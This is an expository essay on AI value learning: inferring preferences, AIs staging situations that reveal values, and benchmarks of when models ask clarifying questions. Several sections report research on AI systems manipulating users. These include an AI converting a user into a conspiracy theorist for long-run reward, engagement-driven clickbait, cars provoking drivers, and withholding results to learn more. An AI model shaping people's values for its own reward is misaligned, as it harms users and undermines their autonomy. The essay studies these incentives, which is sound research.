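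The explorer was unsure about a place and not about her own values, but the same reasoning applies to Alice. Machine-learning researchers use the name inverse active sensing for the general problem of working back from the evidence an agent gathers to its goals and costs. A simple program for Alice and Bob could assume that people choose noisily, and pay a price $c$ for a verdict worth $V$ to them with probability

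$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V - c)}}$$

With $V = 4$ for Alice and $V = 0$ for Bob, an observer who starts at 50% would reach these probabilities that the person is Alice.

| Price of the verdict | If she takes it | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 3% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 97% | 34% |
| 6 | 98% | 47% |

Buying becomes stronger evidence as the price rises, and declining becomes weaker evidence. At a price of 6, almost everyone declines, so the observer learns very little from a refusal. The program treats refusing a free verdict as conclusive because its list of explanations doesn't include people who would rather not know.

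### People who would rather not know

In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (1995), the economist Matthew Rabin compares two people who enjoy something that may harm others, such as eating grapes that exploited workers may have picked. The pleasure is worth $v$, between 0 and 1. The harm, if there is any, counts for 1, and its probability is $q$. Someone with moral preferences cares about the harm itself and eats the grapes if $q \le v$. Someone with a moral rule cares only about her own pleasure, but doesn't allow herself to eat them if $q$ is above a fixed limit.

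If the limit happens to equal $v$, the two people act alike whatever they believe, but they differ in what they want to find out. Suppose $v$ is 0.5 and the probability of harm is 40%, so both eat the grapes. A perfectly reliable report on whether eating them does harm would give each a 60% chance of being able to go on eating. The report would raise the expected value for the person with moral preferences from 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so she would give up as much as 0.2 to get it. The person with the rule gets the full 0.5 without the report and would expect only 0.3 with it, so she would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid reading it.

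The rule-follower doesn't avoid all evidence. If the probability of harm is 60%, neither of them eats the grapes, and each would pay up to 0.2 for the perfect report. But the rule-follower would prefer a vaguer one. Suppose it has an 80% chance of lowering the probability of harm to exactly 50%, and otherwise proves that the grapes are harmful. She would then eat the grapes 80% of the time, and half of those times she would do harm. After the perfect report, she would eat them only 40% of the time. An observer who saw her pay for the vague report might easily think she sincerely wanted to know whether the grapes were harmful.

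Rabin states the model in terms of physical harm but suggests one can read much of it as uncertainty about which moral standard applies. He also finds that the difference largely disappears if people hold themselves fully responsible for how they gather evidence, so that choosing not to look counts as a wrong in itself. The model therefore requires some limit on how closely people watch their own motives.

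By contrast, participants in Acierno and colleagues' first experiment looked for more information about acts they thought were bad. The second experiment showed only a weak tendency to do this. But the participants were judging other people, and nothing they learned could have required them to give up anything they enjoyed. The results therefore don't conflict with Rabin's model, which is about people whose own pleasures are at stake.

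So a person who turns down a free verdict might be like Bob, or might have a moral rule that she doesn't want to trigger. She might also be like a version of Alice who doubts that she would update correctly and so avoids an eloquent philosopher, which Neth argues is reasonable. Her reaction to hearing the verdict anyway can help narrow this down. Bob carries on as before, the rule-follower stops eating grapes if the news is bad, and the self-doubting Alice may change course too.

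An observer could tell those two apart by offering the evidence before the person knows where her own interest lies. Rabin suggests that people should think through moral principles at that stage, before they have a motive to distort them. A rule-follower who hasn't discovered that she likes grapes has no interest to protect by avoiding the philosopher, but the self-doubting Alice has as much reason to do so as before.

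## Whether a learning AI creates situations in which people reveal their values

Most of the tests that distinguish Alice from Bob need someone to set them up, for instance by putting a price on the adviser's verdict. Christiano claimed in the 2018 exchange that an AI would set up such tests by itself. If it was unsure how Alice would respond to moral facts, he argued, it would tend to create situations in which she learned some. He called this a natural response to the uncertainty but didn't derive it. It can be derived by applying Good's theorem to the AI instead of to Alice.

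Suppose the AI aims to do what is best according to the person's correct utility function. It can choose an option for her now, or first arrange a situation, watch her response, and then choose. Arranging the situation, like asking a question, is worthwhile if the expected gain from choosing afterwards outweighs the time and trouble it takes.

The earlier helper knows that $u_1$ is correct if the person is Alice, and thinks the person is equally likely to be Alice or Bob. Option A is worth 10 to Alice and 5 to Bob, and C is worth 6 to either. Without a test, the helper should give A, which is worth 7.5 on average. If the helper tests the person by first presenting the argument for $u_1$, and this would change Alice's mind but not Bob's, it can give Alice A and Bob C. That is worth 8 on average, so the test adds 0.5.

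An AI that doesn't know which function is correct can gain more. Without a test, it gives C, worth 6. If it sends the person to a reliable philosopher, Alice finds out which function is hers and gets 10, while Bob is unmoved and gets 6. The average is again 8, but the gain is now 2.

| Probability that she is Alice | Value of a test if the AI knows that Alice's function is $u_1$ | Value of a test if the AI doesn't know which function is Alice's |
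|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 3.92 |

So Christiano's claim holds for an AI that shares the person's goal, provided that her response could change what the AI does and the resulting improvement outweighs the downside of creating the situation. If the same choice will come up every week for a year, the AI can count the improvement 52 times but the downside only once.

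### When the AI has no reason to run the test

An AI gains nothing from the test if it would do the same thing after every response, as happens if C scores 11. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of a dishwashing robot. If every reward function it considers possible favours using soap, it doesn't need to find out which is correct. They also suggest that queries should be timely, so that a robot doesn't ask about the colour of the walls when it should be baking a cake.

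In other cases the AI needs the answer but can get it by asking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant that has to book one of four flights: \$1 for nine hours, \$2 for five, \$6 for two or \$9 for one. The traveller says she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant takes to mean that an hour matters nine times as much as a dollar. Her past bookings suggest the opposite ratio. If the assistant gives each ratio equal weight, its best choice is the \$2 flight, with an expected score of −35. If it knew the right ratio, it could book a flight that scores −18, which is 17 points better. Asking her may be enough to find out, so the assistant has no reason to stage an experiment.

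Alice doesn't know which utility function is hers, but she can say that she is unsure. The AI may therefore be able to ask her a question instead of running the test in the middle column of the table above, where it only needs to find out whether she is a value learner. A question can't replace the test in the right-hand column, because nobody knows yet which utility function is hers.

The meeting may also use up more than the test is worth. If it takes an afternoon worth 1 point, the test in the middle column is never worth running, because its value is at most 0.8 points. The test in the right-hand column is worth running only if the AI is more than 25% sure that the person is Alice.

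Christiano's claim is also in tension with his point about breakfast. An observer who has reached 98% by watching Alice's habits would gain only 0.02 points by testing whether she is a value learner. An AI therefore has less reason to intervene when it can learn more by watching. It would still have a motive to help Alice learn something that neither of them knows.

### Revealing, teaching and changing

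Good's theorem assumes that the test doesn't affect which utility function is correct. That is hard to guarantee with people. Suppose an AI notices that a woman eats meat every day in a canteen that serves little else. It arranges for her to eat for a month at a restaurant with a varied menu, at a table where people discuss farming. By the end, she orders vegetarian food every day.

The month may have revealed a value she already had, if she always preferred vegetarian food but the canteen didn't offer any. In that case, only the AI has learned something. Or the month may have taught her something, if she was unsure whether animal suffering mattered and heard an argument that she accepts as sound by standards she already held. Her probabilities would have changed, but the correct utility function would have stayed the same. Finally, the month may have changed what she values, if she wanted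 to fit in with her companions and adopted their convictions as well as their food choices. She would have adopted the opposite convictions if her companions had held them.

All three explanations predict that she will order lentils tomorrow. If each gives that a probability of 95%, seeing her do it doesn't change the AI's odds for any of them. Her own report doesn't settle which explanation is right either, because a person whose values have changed will usually approve of the new ones and may sincerely describe the change as a discovery.

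Other evidence can help the AI judge whether the month taught her something or merely changed her. If she ordered vegetarian food whenever she travelled, the month probably revealed an old preference. The AI could also wait until she has left the table and see whether the habit lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people who learn from an argument keep the new habit for a year, compared with 40% of those who pick it up from company. If the AI began at 50/50 and she kept the habit for a year, it would be 69% confident that the month taught her something. But to estimate such rates, someone must already know which people learned and which merely changed. A lasting habit doesn't prove that a person learned, because some mere changes also last for life.

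### Choosing environments that reveal a reward function

The best formal results concern only how situations reveal values. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who can choose the environments in which an agent acts. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square $x$. Only $x$ may be rewarding, or square $y$ may be mildly rewarding too, with the agent passing through it when it lies on a shortest path. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent chooses $y$ over $x$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4, then $y$ must have some value, which the observer can roughly estimate from the distances.

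Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can build any environment can learn a reward function to any precision, except for its scale. No experiment can reveal the scale, which they treat as a harmless matter of units.

Their method has two stages. In the first, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state of each pair to stay in. The observer discards the rejected states, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst state. In the second stage, the observer offers the agent a choice between each of the other states for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent takes the gamble, the observer worsens its odds in the next environment, and if the agent refuses, the observer improves them. Each choice halves the range of values the state could have. A single environment can test all the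 states at once. With 100 states and a precision of 1% of the range, each of the three searches takes about seven environments, so about 20 are enough. In general, the number of environments grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, for $d$ states and precision $\varepsilon$.

An observer who used this method on Alice or Bob would recover the same function, the average of $u_1$ and $u_2$. The proof that they make the same choices covers every menu and gamble that contains no moral evidence. Amin and Singh consider only agents whose rewards are settled. An AI that rearranges the maze's walls won't find out that Alice is unsure of her values unless it also adds a source of moral evidence, such as a philosopher.

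Real observers can't build whatever environment they like, so Amin and Singh also tested an observer that could only place walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. Their adaptive method looked for the maze that would rule out the most reward functions even if the agent's behaviour revealed as little as possible. They measured the largest error on any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

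| How the observer chose mazes | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | more than 5 |
| 25 random mazes, better of two methods | 0.97 |
| 16 mazes chosen adaptively | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes chosen adaptively | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement comes from watching the agent in many mazes instead of one, and choosing the mazes well reduces the error further. The observer saw what the agent would do from every square in each maze, and the agent never made mistakes. People do make mistakes, and an observer can't see what they would do in every situation.

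This kind of experimentation could also be useful in an assistance game. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), cooperative inverse reinforcement learning considers only a single task, so more than one reward function can still fit the person's behavior. The paper suggests combining the two approaches, so that the person helps the machine learn and the machine observes her in several tasks.

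### Why hard decisions reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show which situations are worth looking for. Their decision-maker chooses between two actions without being certain which is correct. For example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be having a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of $c$, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of $1-c$. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats the patient when the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$.

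If the test results always settle the diagnosis, the doctor treats the sick and sends the rest home whatever $c$ is, and the observer learns nothing about how the doctor weighs the two mistakes. Borderline patients show where the threshold lies. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, after seeing

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

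decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If all probabilities of a heart attack are equally common, then $p_c = 1$, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738. If no case is uncertain, no number of decisions is enough.

They extend the result to doctors who ignore some of the evidence. It holds even when the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctors ignore, although the observer then needs to observe more decisions. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer still assumes that each doctor picks the best of the rules based on the evidence they use.

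The doctor is unsure about the patient but knows exactly how much each mistake matters. A doctor evenly split between $c = 0.2$ and $c = 0.8$ would have the same threshold, 0.5, as one who was sure that $c$ was 0.5. As with Alice and Bob, hard cases therefore reveal the weights behind a choice but not whether the person choosing is unsure about them.

Laidlaw and Russell only observe decisions, without interfering. An AI that could interfere, and whose only goal was to learn the doctor's values, would have a reason to withhold the test results, because the doctor's decisions reveal more without them. An AI that shared the doctor's goal would weigh the harm to patients against what it could learn, and would almost always hand over the results.

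### Cars that test drivers

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a simulated car that provokes a reaction in order to learn about another driver. The car doesn't know whether the driver is attentive or distracted. If it stays in its lane, both kinds of driver do much the same thing. If it edges into the driver's lane, an attentive driver brakes or speeds up, and a distracted one may carry on. Suppose 90% of attentive drivers react, compared with 20% of distracted ones. The manoeuvre would then supply about 0.4 bits to a car that started at 50/50. (The percentages are invented.)

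The car predicts how each kind of driver would respond and picks the actions it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about which kind it is facing. It trades this off against its ordinary goals, such as avoiding collisions. In simulation, the car edged into the driver's lane on a motorway, braked in front of the driver, and crept forward at a junction, although nobody had programmed these manoeuvres individually.

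Sadigh and colleagues then tested eight people aged 21 to 26 in a driving simulator. Each drove attentively in some runs and played a phone game in others. The active car assigned a higher probability to the driver's true state than a passive car did, whether the driver was attentive or distracted. Averaged over both cars, the probability assigned to "attentive" was 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. The active car also backed off to stay safe when a driver failed to react.

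This is good evidence that a machine can invent situations to learn about people, and that real people's reactions to them are informative. It is weaker evidence for Christiano's claim, because Sadigh and colleagues rewarded the car directly for reducing its uncertainty. An agent with that reward will provoke drivers even when what it learns makes no difference to its route. The car was also learning whether drivers were paying attention, which the experimenters could control by handing someone a phone. Experimenters cannot assign a participant values in the same way and then check whether the machine identified them.

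*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) comes closer to studying values. In its driving simulations, a car that probes a human agent to learn about the human's underlying utility does better overall than a car that learns passively. Like the earlier work, the paper assumes that the human doesn't change during the interaction. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail, because a defensive driver may become more aggressive if the robot keeps probing. The car would then mistake aggression it had caused for a trait the driver already had.

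### Helping someone who is still learning what she likes

The closest experimental test of Christiano's claim uses a robot that gets no bonus for gathering information. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who doesn't yet know her own preferences. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. In each round the person suggests an arm, and the robot decides which arm to pull. The robot tries to maximize her total payout, but it sees only her suggestions, while she sees the payout from each pull.

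Chan and colleagues ran experiments of 50 rounds with four arms, each giving a reward of 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. The people were computer programs that followed various learning strategies. The researchers trained a neural network to assist each strategy, then tried a variant in which the robot had to choose in each round between pulling an arm itself and letting the person pull one.

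In this variant, the robot began by pulling all the arms about equally often, so that the person could find out what each was worth. It then let her choose and watched what she preferred. For the remaining rounds, it pulled the arm it thought was best. The robot started this way only when its model of the person took into account that she was still learning. A robot that assumed she already knew the best arm just watched her choose and then acted.

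As Christiano predicted, a machine whose only goal was the person's payout created situations in which she learned her preferences. It did this because her later choices were its only source of information about the payouts, and it could learn little from them until she had tried the arms herself.

Chan and colleagues also prove that such help can work in the long run. Suppose the person most often suggests whichever arm has given the best rewards so far. The robot can then make her try every arm again from time to time, at longer and longer intervals, so that the pair eventually pull the best arm almost every time. This would help a shopper who has bought the same cheese for twenty years because she never tried another. But a robot that buys whatever she has bought most often can leave her stuck with the old cheese. If her first taste of a better one happens to be bad, she goes back to the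 old kind, the robot takes this as her preference, and neither learns that the other is better.

A more surprising result concerns a person who stays with an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss. She does badly alone because she keeps abandoning the best arm, but the robot can tell for certain from her next suggestion whether the last pull paid. With the robot's help, she earned 3.75 more points over the 50 rounds than she did alone, finishing 3.5 points short of the total from always pulling the best arm. The best unassisted strategy finished 3.2 points short. Across twelve strategies, the more information a person's first five choices carried about the best arm, the better the pair did (a correlation of −0.82 with the points they lost).

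Chan and colleagues derive from this that a robot needs at least 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits of information from the person's choices to pick the best of 16 arms 90% of the time, however much computing power it has.

A wrong model of the person can make help harmful. When the robot assumed that the person who switches arms after losses already knew the best arm, its help lowered her total by 1.97 points. Nobody knows which learning strategies real people follow, and Chan and colleagues did not test any real people. The arms' payouts also stayed fixed, so the robot could teach the person about her preferences but could not change them.

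Even with fixed payouts, designers have to decide what counts as a mistake. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) add a risk-averse person and let the robot see the rewards. The robot uses its knowledge of the person to eliminate this bias, which helps someone who would agree that her caution was an error. But as Neth pointed out, some people want a machine to share their attitude to risk, and for them this robot would override a value it ought to have learned.

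### Shaping preferences instead of discovering them

Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, notes that a vehicle that can explain its manoeuvres and prepare a driver to take control helps shape the behaviour it observes. Whether older findings about drivers still apply depends partly on how the vehicle elicits that behaviour. The same concern applies to an AI that learns people's values. If it gains by making people easier to satisfy, being able to create situations gives it a way to do so.

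*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this worry. The person has a state of mind $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The AI's actions can change $\theta$. Designers must therefore decide which reward function to use to evaluate each event, since the model does not specify one.

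An obvious choice is to score each event by the person's preferences at the time. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show a user conspiracy theories that he doesn't want to see. The first showing scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing scores 100. By the third step the AI has gained more than it lost, so it will always convert him if it plans at least that far ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible states. If the AI can get a higher average reward from the person after a permanent change than before it, it has an incentive to cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead. They consider recommender systems that maximise long-run engagement close to this design.

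Judging everything by the person's original values doesn't fully solve the problem. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he hates it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry, which changes his values, and then keep him there, even though each further day scores −10 by his new values.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. They conclude that each one either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. Alice's case shows the drawback of this caution. Suppose an AI can either leave her alone, in which case she takes C, or send her to a perfect philosopher, after which she takes A or B with equal probability. The table shows how the AI scores each action if only the final option matters.

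| Whose values judge the outcome | Send her to the philosopher | Leave her alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the end | 10 | 6 |
| Hers at the start | 5 | 6 |
| Those she would have had without the AI | 5 | 6 |
| Every set she might come to have, each of which must approve | 5 by each | 6 by each |

Under Alice's initial values, A and B are each worth 5. Under $u_1$ alone, the meeting is equally likely to lead to A, worth 10, or B, worth 0, so its expected value is also 5. An AI following any of the three cautious rules therefore refuses a meeting that Alice would give up as many as 4 points to have.

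Every number in the table would stay the same if Bob replaced Alice and the philosopher were replaced by a hypnotist who leaves Bob devoted to $u_1$ or $u_2$ at random. The rule that sends Alice to the philosopher would therefore also send Bob to the hypnotist, while any rule that protects Bob would leave Alice ignorant. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their conspiracy example, where the influence can seem desirable if a different story is told about the same numbers. The mathematical structure alone may therefore not be enough to determine which rule is right.

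Dewey's value learner can tell the two cases apart because it estimates which function is correct. For Alice, one of the two functions was correct all along, so the meeting is worth 10. Bob's correct function was the average, so the hypnotist gives him something worth 5. If the AI can't tell whether a conversation will teach or change the person, the calculation is the same as for the helper who couldn't tell Alice from Bob, and the AI should go ahead if teaching is more than 20% likely. But it needs a good estimate of that probability before it arranges the conversation, and the person's behaviour afterwards may not improve the estimate, since she will pursue $u_1$ or $u_2$ either way.

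An AI that wrongly assumes people's values are fixed doesn't face this decision. It will count everything it sees after the conversation as a discovery. The probing cars and the bandit robot both assume that values are fixed, so their results don't show what such machines would do to people whose values can change.

### What the safeguards cost in information

A designer could forbid the AI to influence the person's values at all. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how her state of mind develops and how it would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Since her state of mind includes her beliefs, this bans teaching as well as manipulation. The AI could still offer her a choice between flights, as long as the offer didn't change her outlook, but it could never show her an argument she wouldn't otherwise have seen. In most of the paper's examples, the only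 policy this rule allows is to do nothing.

A milder rule is to judge outcomes by the values the person would have had without the AI, much like Armstrong's counterfactual repair. Her response to the philosopher would then count only as evidence of what she would have come to value anyway. This protects her from hypnotists, but the AI has to estimate how her values would have developed without it. The AI also no longer tries to help her reach a better view than she would have reached alone.

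An AI that looks only one step ahead won't pursue schemes whose benefits come later. It also won't spend several rounds at the start letting the person learn, as the bandit robot does. It can still influence people badly, though. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now but erodes a user's trust later, so only a short-sighted system chooses it.

Designers could instead restrict the AI to experiments after which it could still score well on every candidate utility function. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a penalty based on how much an action lowers the best score the agent could still achieve on each candidate. Suppose an experiment leaves the best achievable score on $u_1$ at 10 but lowers it on $u_2$ from 10 to 4. At even odds the penalty is 0.5 × 6 = 3, multiplied by a weight that the designers choose. The agent can start on an ambitious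 plan and pause to learn more before it takes a step that would close off an option. Under this rule an AI could suggest a month of different lunches but would hesitate to suggest emigrating, even if emigrating would teach the person more. For the rule to protect the person's old values after an experiment, the AI also has to keep them among its candidates, which leaves it unsure for longer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend something similar when a person's words and actions point to different reward functions: the agent should spread its probability over both and over the compromises between them.

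The person can also decide which experiments to accept. Sadigh and colleagues didn't test whether drivers minded the probing, and they warn that people might not always react well. Advance notice would spoil some tests, because a distracted driver who hears that the car is about to swerve is no longer distracted. It does much less harm when the aim is to teach. Alice can know that she is about to hear an argument for $u_1$ and still judge it on its merits. She can't approve in advance arguments that nobody has thought of yet, but she can agree to hear philosophers and refuse hypnotists. The AI might never have inferred that distinction from her later choices.

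## Whether present AI systems ask what their users want

The agents in the theory have a list of possible utility functions and a probability for each. Language models such as GPT and Claude have no such explicit list. Their developers train them to produce text that people or automated graders score highly. A model that asks which file its user means may be responding to how useful the answer would be, or it may have learned to ask whenever a request sounds vague. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. Other training may discourage questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward replies that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this method may discourage questions because it usually rewards each reply on its own, and the benefit of a question comes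 later.

One way to separate the two explanations is to vary the benefit of an answer and the penalty for asking. A value learner weighs one against the other, so it should ask more when a request is really ambiguous and when a mistake would do more harm, and less when questions are more of a burden.

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure which folder its user wants deleted. If deleting the wrong one would lose 10 points, asking gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on average. If the user could restore the folder, so that the mistake would lose 0.5 points, asking gains 0.05. With a penalty of 0.2 points per question, the assistant should ask in the first case and go ahead in the second, although it is equally unsure in both. An assistant that always asks when it is less than 95% sure would ask in both cases.

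A model might also pass this test because its training happened to cover enough cases of each kind. Passing shows that the model asks questions when the answers would be valuable, but not what computation produces those questions.

### Tests with missing information

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether models ask for information they need. Annotators put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might ask for a count of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The model could ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague supplied the missing detail if asked about one of the gaps. In a check of the tasks, models without these answers solved at most 5% of them.

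The results for the database tasks were as follows. A task counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three tries.

| Model | Solved with all details supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
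| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps or solved more than 9.4% of the tasks. (The paper's running text gives the best scores in the two domains as 38% and 12%.)

The drop in tasks solved makes it seem that the models asked less often than they did. A model that asks about each of four gaps 61% of the time will cover all four in only 14% of tries, if the gaps are independent. Over three tries, it has about a 36% chance of covering them all at least once, close to Claude's 39.3%. The share of gaps a model asked about is therefore a better measure of its tendency to ask.

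Even that share is low, given that the questions were free to ask and their answers decided success or failure. But a model can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed, and many gaps became visible only as it worked. When Trinh and colleagues took away the tools for exploring the database, the share of gaps Claude asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Some of the failures they examined fit this explanation, because the model was confident in a false belief and never detected a gap. In others, it detected a great deal of uncertainty and still made the error.

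*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when simply asked to answer it. This suggests that failing to notice ambiguity is only part of the problem. The Claude models asked most often. Supplying background passages made models ask less, and this effect was stronger for unambiguous questions than for ambiguous ones. An agent that asks because it is unsure would show the same difference, although the models' rates of asking were low throughout.

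A low rate of asking isn't necessarily a mistake. If a chatbot guesses wrong about which of two films someone means, the person can correct it in a few words. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared human and machine behaviour and found that people don't often ask when language is ambiguous, mostly because the ambiguity seems to be a deliberate way of keeping the conversation short. Models designed to reason at length asked more often than other models, but the comparison didn't measure whether the questions were useful.

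### When the answer is still worth having

A better test needs some estimate of how much each answer would help the agent. To provide one, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks that agents can otherwise do and ran agents on the altered tasks. They sorted 285 of these tasks into those where the agents always failed, those where results varied, and those where the agents worked out the missing detail themselves. An agent that responds to the value of answers should ask often in the first group and hardly ever in the last.

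On one set of tasks, in which agents used a variety of software tools, being able to ask questions raised five models' average success rate by 20 percentage points when one detail was missing and by 34 points when two were missing. Overall, GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models too little.

The wording of the request also mattered. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice. The agent lacks the same information either way, so the value of asking should be about the same. The difference in behavior therefore looks more like habit than a response to that value.

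In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used 84 of these tasks to measure how the value of an answer changes as an agent works. They stopped agents from asking questions and gave them the missing detail at a set point. The table shows the share of tool-use tasks that agents solved at least once in three tries.

| When the agent received the detail | Missing detail: what to produce | Missing detail: which data to use |
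|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Suppose a question bothers a user as much as a 5-percentage-point drop in the chance of success. An agent that has done 10% or 30% of the work should then ask what to produce, because the answer raises the chance of success by 38 or 10 points, respectively. After 50% of the work, the answer adds only 4 points, so the agent should continue without asking. These figures come from small samples, and the benefit of an answer doesn't always decline this way. On a set of programming tasks, learning about a missing rule after 90% of the work still raised success from 56% to 68%.

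Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide whether to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average after 43% and 50% of the work, respectively. An answer about what to produce stops being useful at around that point.

The comparison is approximate, because these sessions used simulated office tasks and the clearest measurements of value came from the tool-use tasks. An agent may also need to start work before it can discover that something is missing, just as the painting robot should ask about wallpaper only once it finds some. But this is a better reason to delay asking about a missing data source than about an unclear goal, which the agent can see in the request. Gemini never asked a question, which would make sense only if every question carried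 a penalty larger than the gain from its answer, and nothing in the experiment suggests that.

These tests provide some evidence about how models handle ambiguity, but neither set varied the stakes of a task or the penalty for asking to see whether the models asked more or fewer questions. Pu and colleagues studied the value and the burden of questions separately and left weighing them together to future work.

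### An agent that calculates the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the value-of-information rule into an agent in *Value of Information*. A language model lists what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility. For every question it might ask, the model predicts the possible answers and how each would change these probabilities. A program then works out which question has the largest expected gain, and the agent asks that question if the gain exceeds a fixed penalty.

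They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, predicting which flight a traveller would choose, and shopping online. The following table gives the average number of questions the models asked when each question carried a penalty of 0.01 or 0.05 points.

| Task | GPT-4.1, penalty 0.01 | GPT-4.1, penalty 0.05 | Gemini, penalty 0.01 | Gemini, penalty 0.05 |
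|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, worth 1 point | 11.80 | 11.46 | 8.48 | 4.20 |
| Diagnosis, worth 10 points | 8.07 | 7.99 | 7.63 | 6.99 |
| Flight | 1.49 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 1.07 |
| Shopping | 2.95 | 1.74 | 2.15 | 1.20 |

In every case, the agent asked fewer questions when the penalty rose. With Gemini, the number fell by half for the animals and by only 8% for the diagnoses, as expected if a correct diagnosis is worth ten times as much. But the tasks differed in more than their stakes, since there were 100 possible animals and only 15 diseases.

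A separate test of stakes is less necessary for an agent that follows this rule exactly, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on its choices as dividing the penalty for asking by ten. If it asks more when the penalty is smaller, it will also ask more when the stakes are higher, as long as its probabilities stay the same. A language model that decides for itself when to ask need not treat the two changes alike.

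Dong and colleagues also let the models decide when they knew enough. GPT-4.1 then asked 17.8 questions about each animal and 6.3 about each patient, even though the diagnosis was worth more. This isn't a fair test of the model's sensitivity to stakes, because the instructions didn't mention the reward or the penalty.

The calculating agent did well at low penalties. In the animal and diagnosis tasks, Gemini's combined score at a penalty of 0.05 was 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best of the simpler methods. At 0.10 it fell behind, 1.38 to 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates wouldn't expect to do worse than never asking, because it can always act without asking. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Its stated confidence also matched its accuracy less closely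 for diseases than for animals.

This agent comes close to passing the test, but that is because Dong and colleagues wrote the rule for whether it asks. The language model only supplies the questions and probabilities.

### Training models to ask

Developers can also train models to ask good questions. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, scores the whole conversation by how well it serves the user's goal, and trains the model to prefer replies with better continuations. This method rewards a question only if it improves the later conversation, which is also a value learner's reason for asking.

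Trinh and colleagues reward models more directly for asking questions. Their measure combines the share of gaps a model asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant, and it is low if either share is low. A model that asked about 80% of the gaps, but with only four relevant questions out of fifty, would score 14.5%. Training on a reward based on this measure made a mid-sized model ask better questions and solve more tasks. The improvement carried over between database and programming work, which is evidence that the model learned more than a habit tied to particular phrases. But the measure counts every gap equally, so it offers no extra reward for asking more when a mistake would do more harm.

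*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses counterfactual information gain to teach models when to ask clarifying questions. Its simulated user doesn't have the final answer, gives one detail at a time and pushes back on vague questions, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by asking for "more details" on every request.

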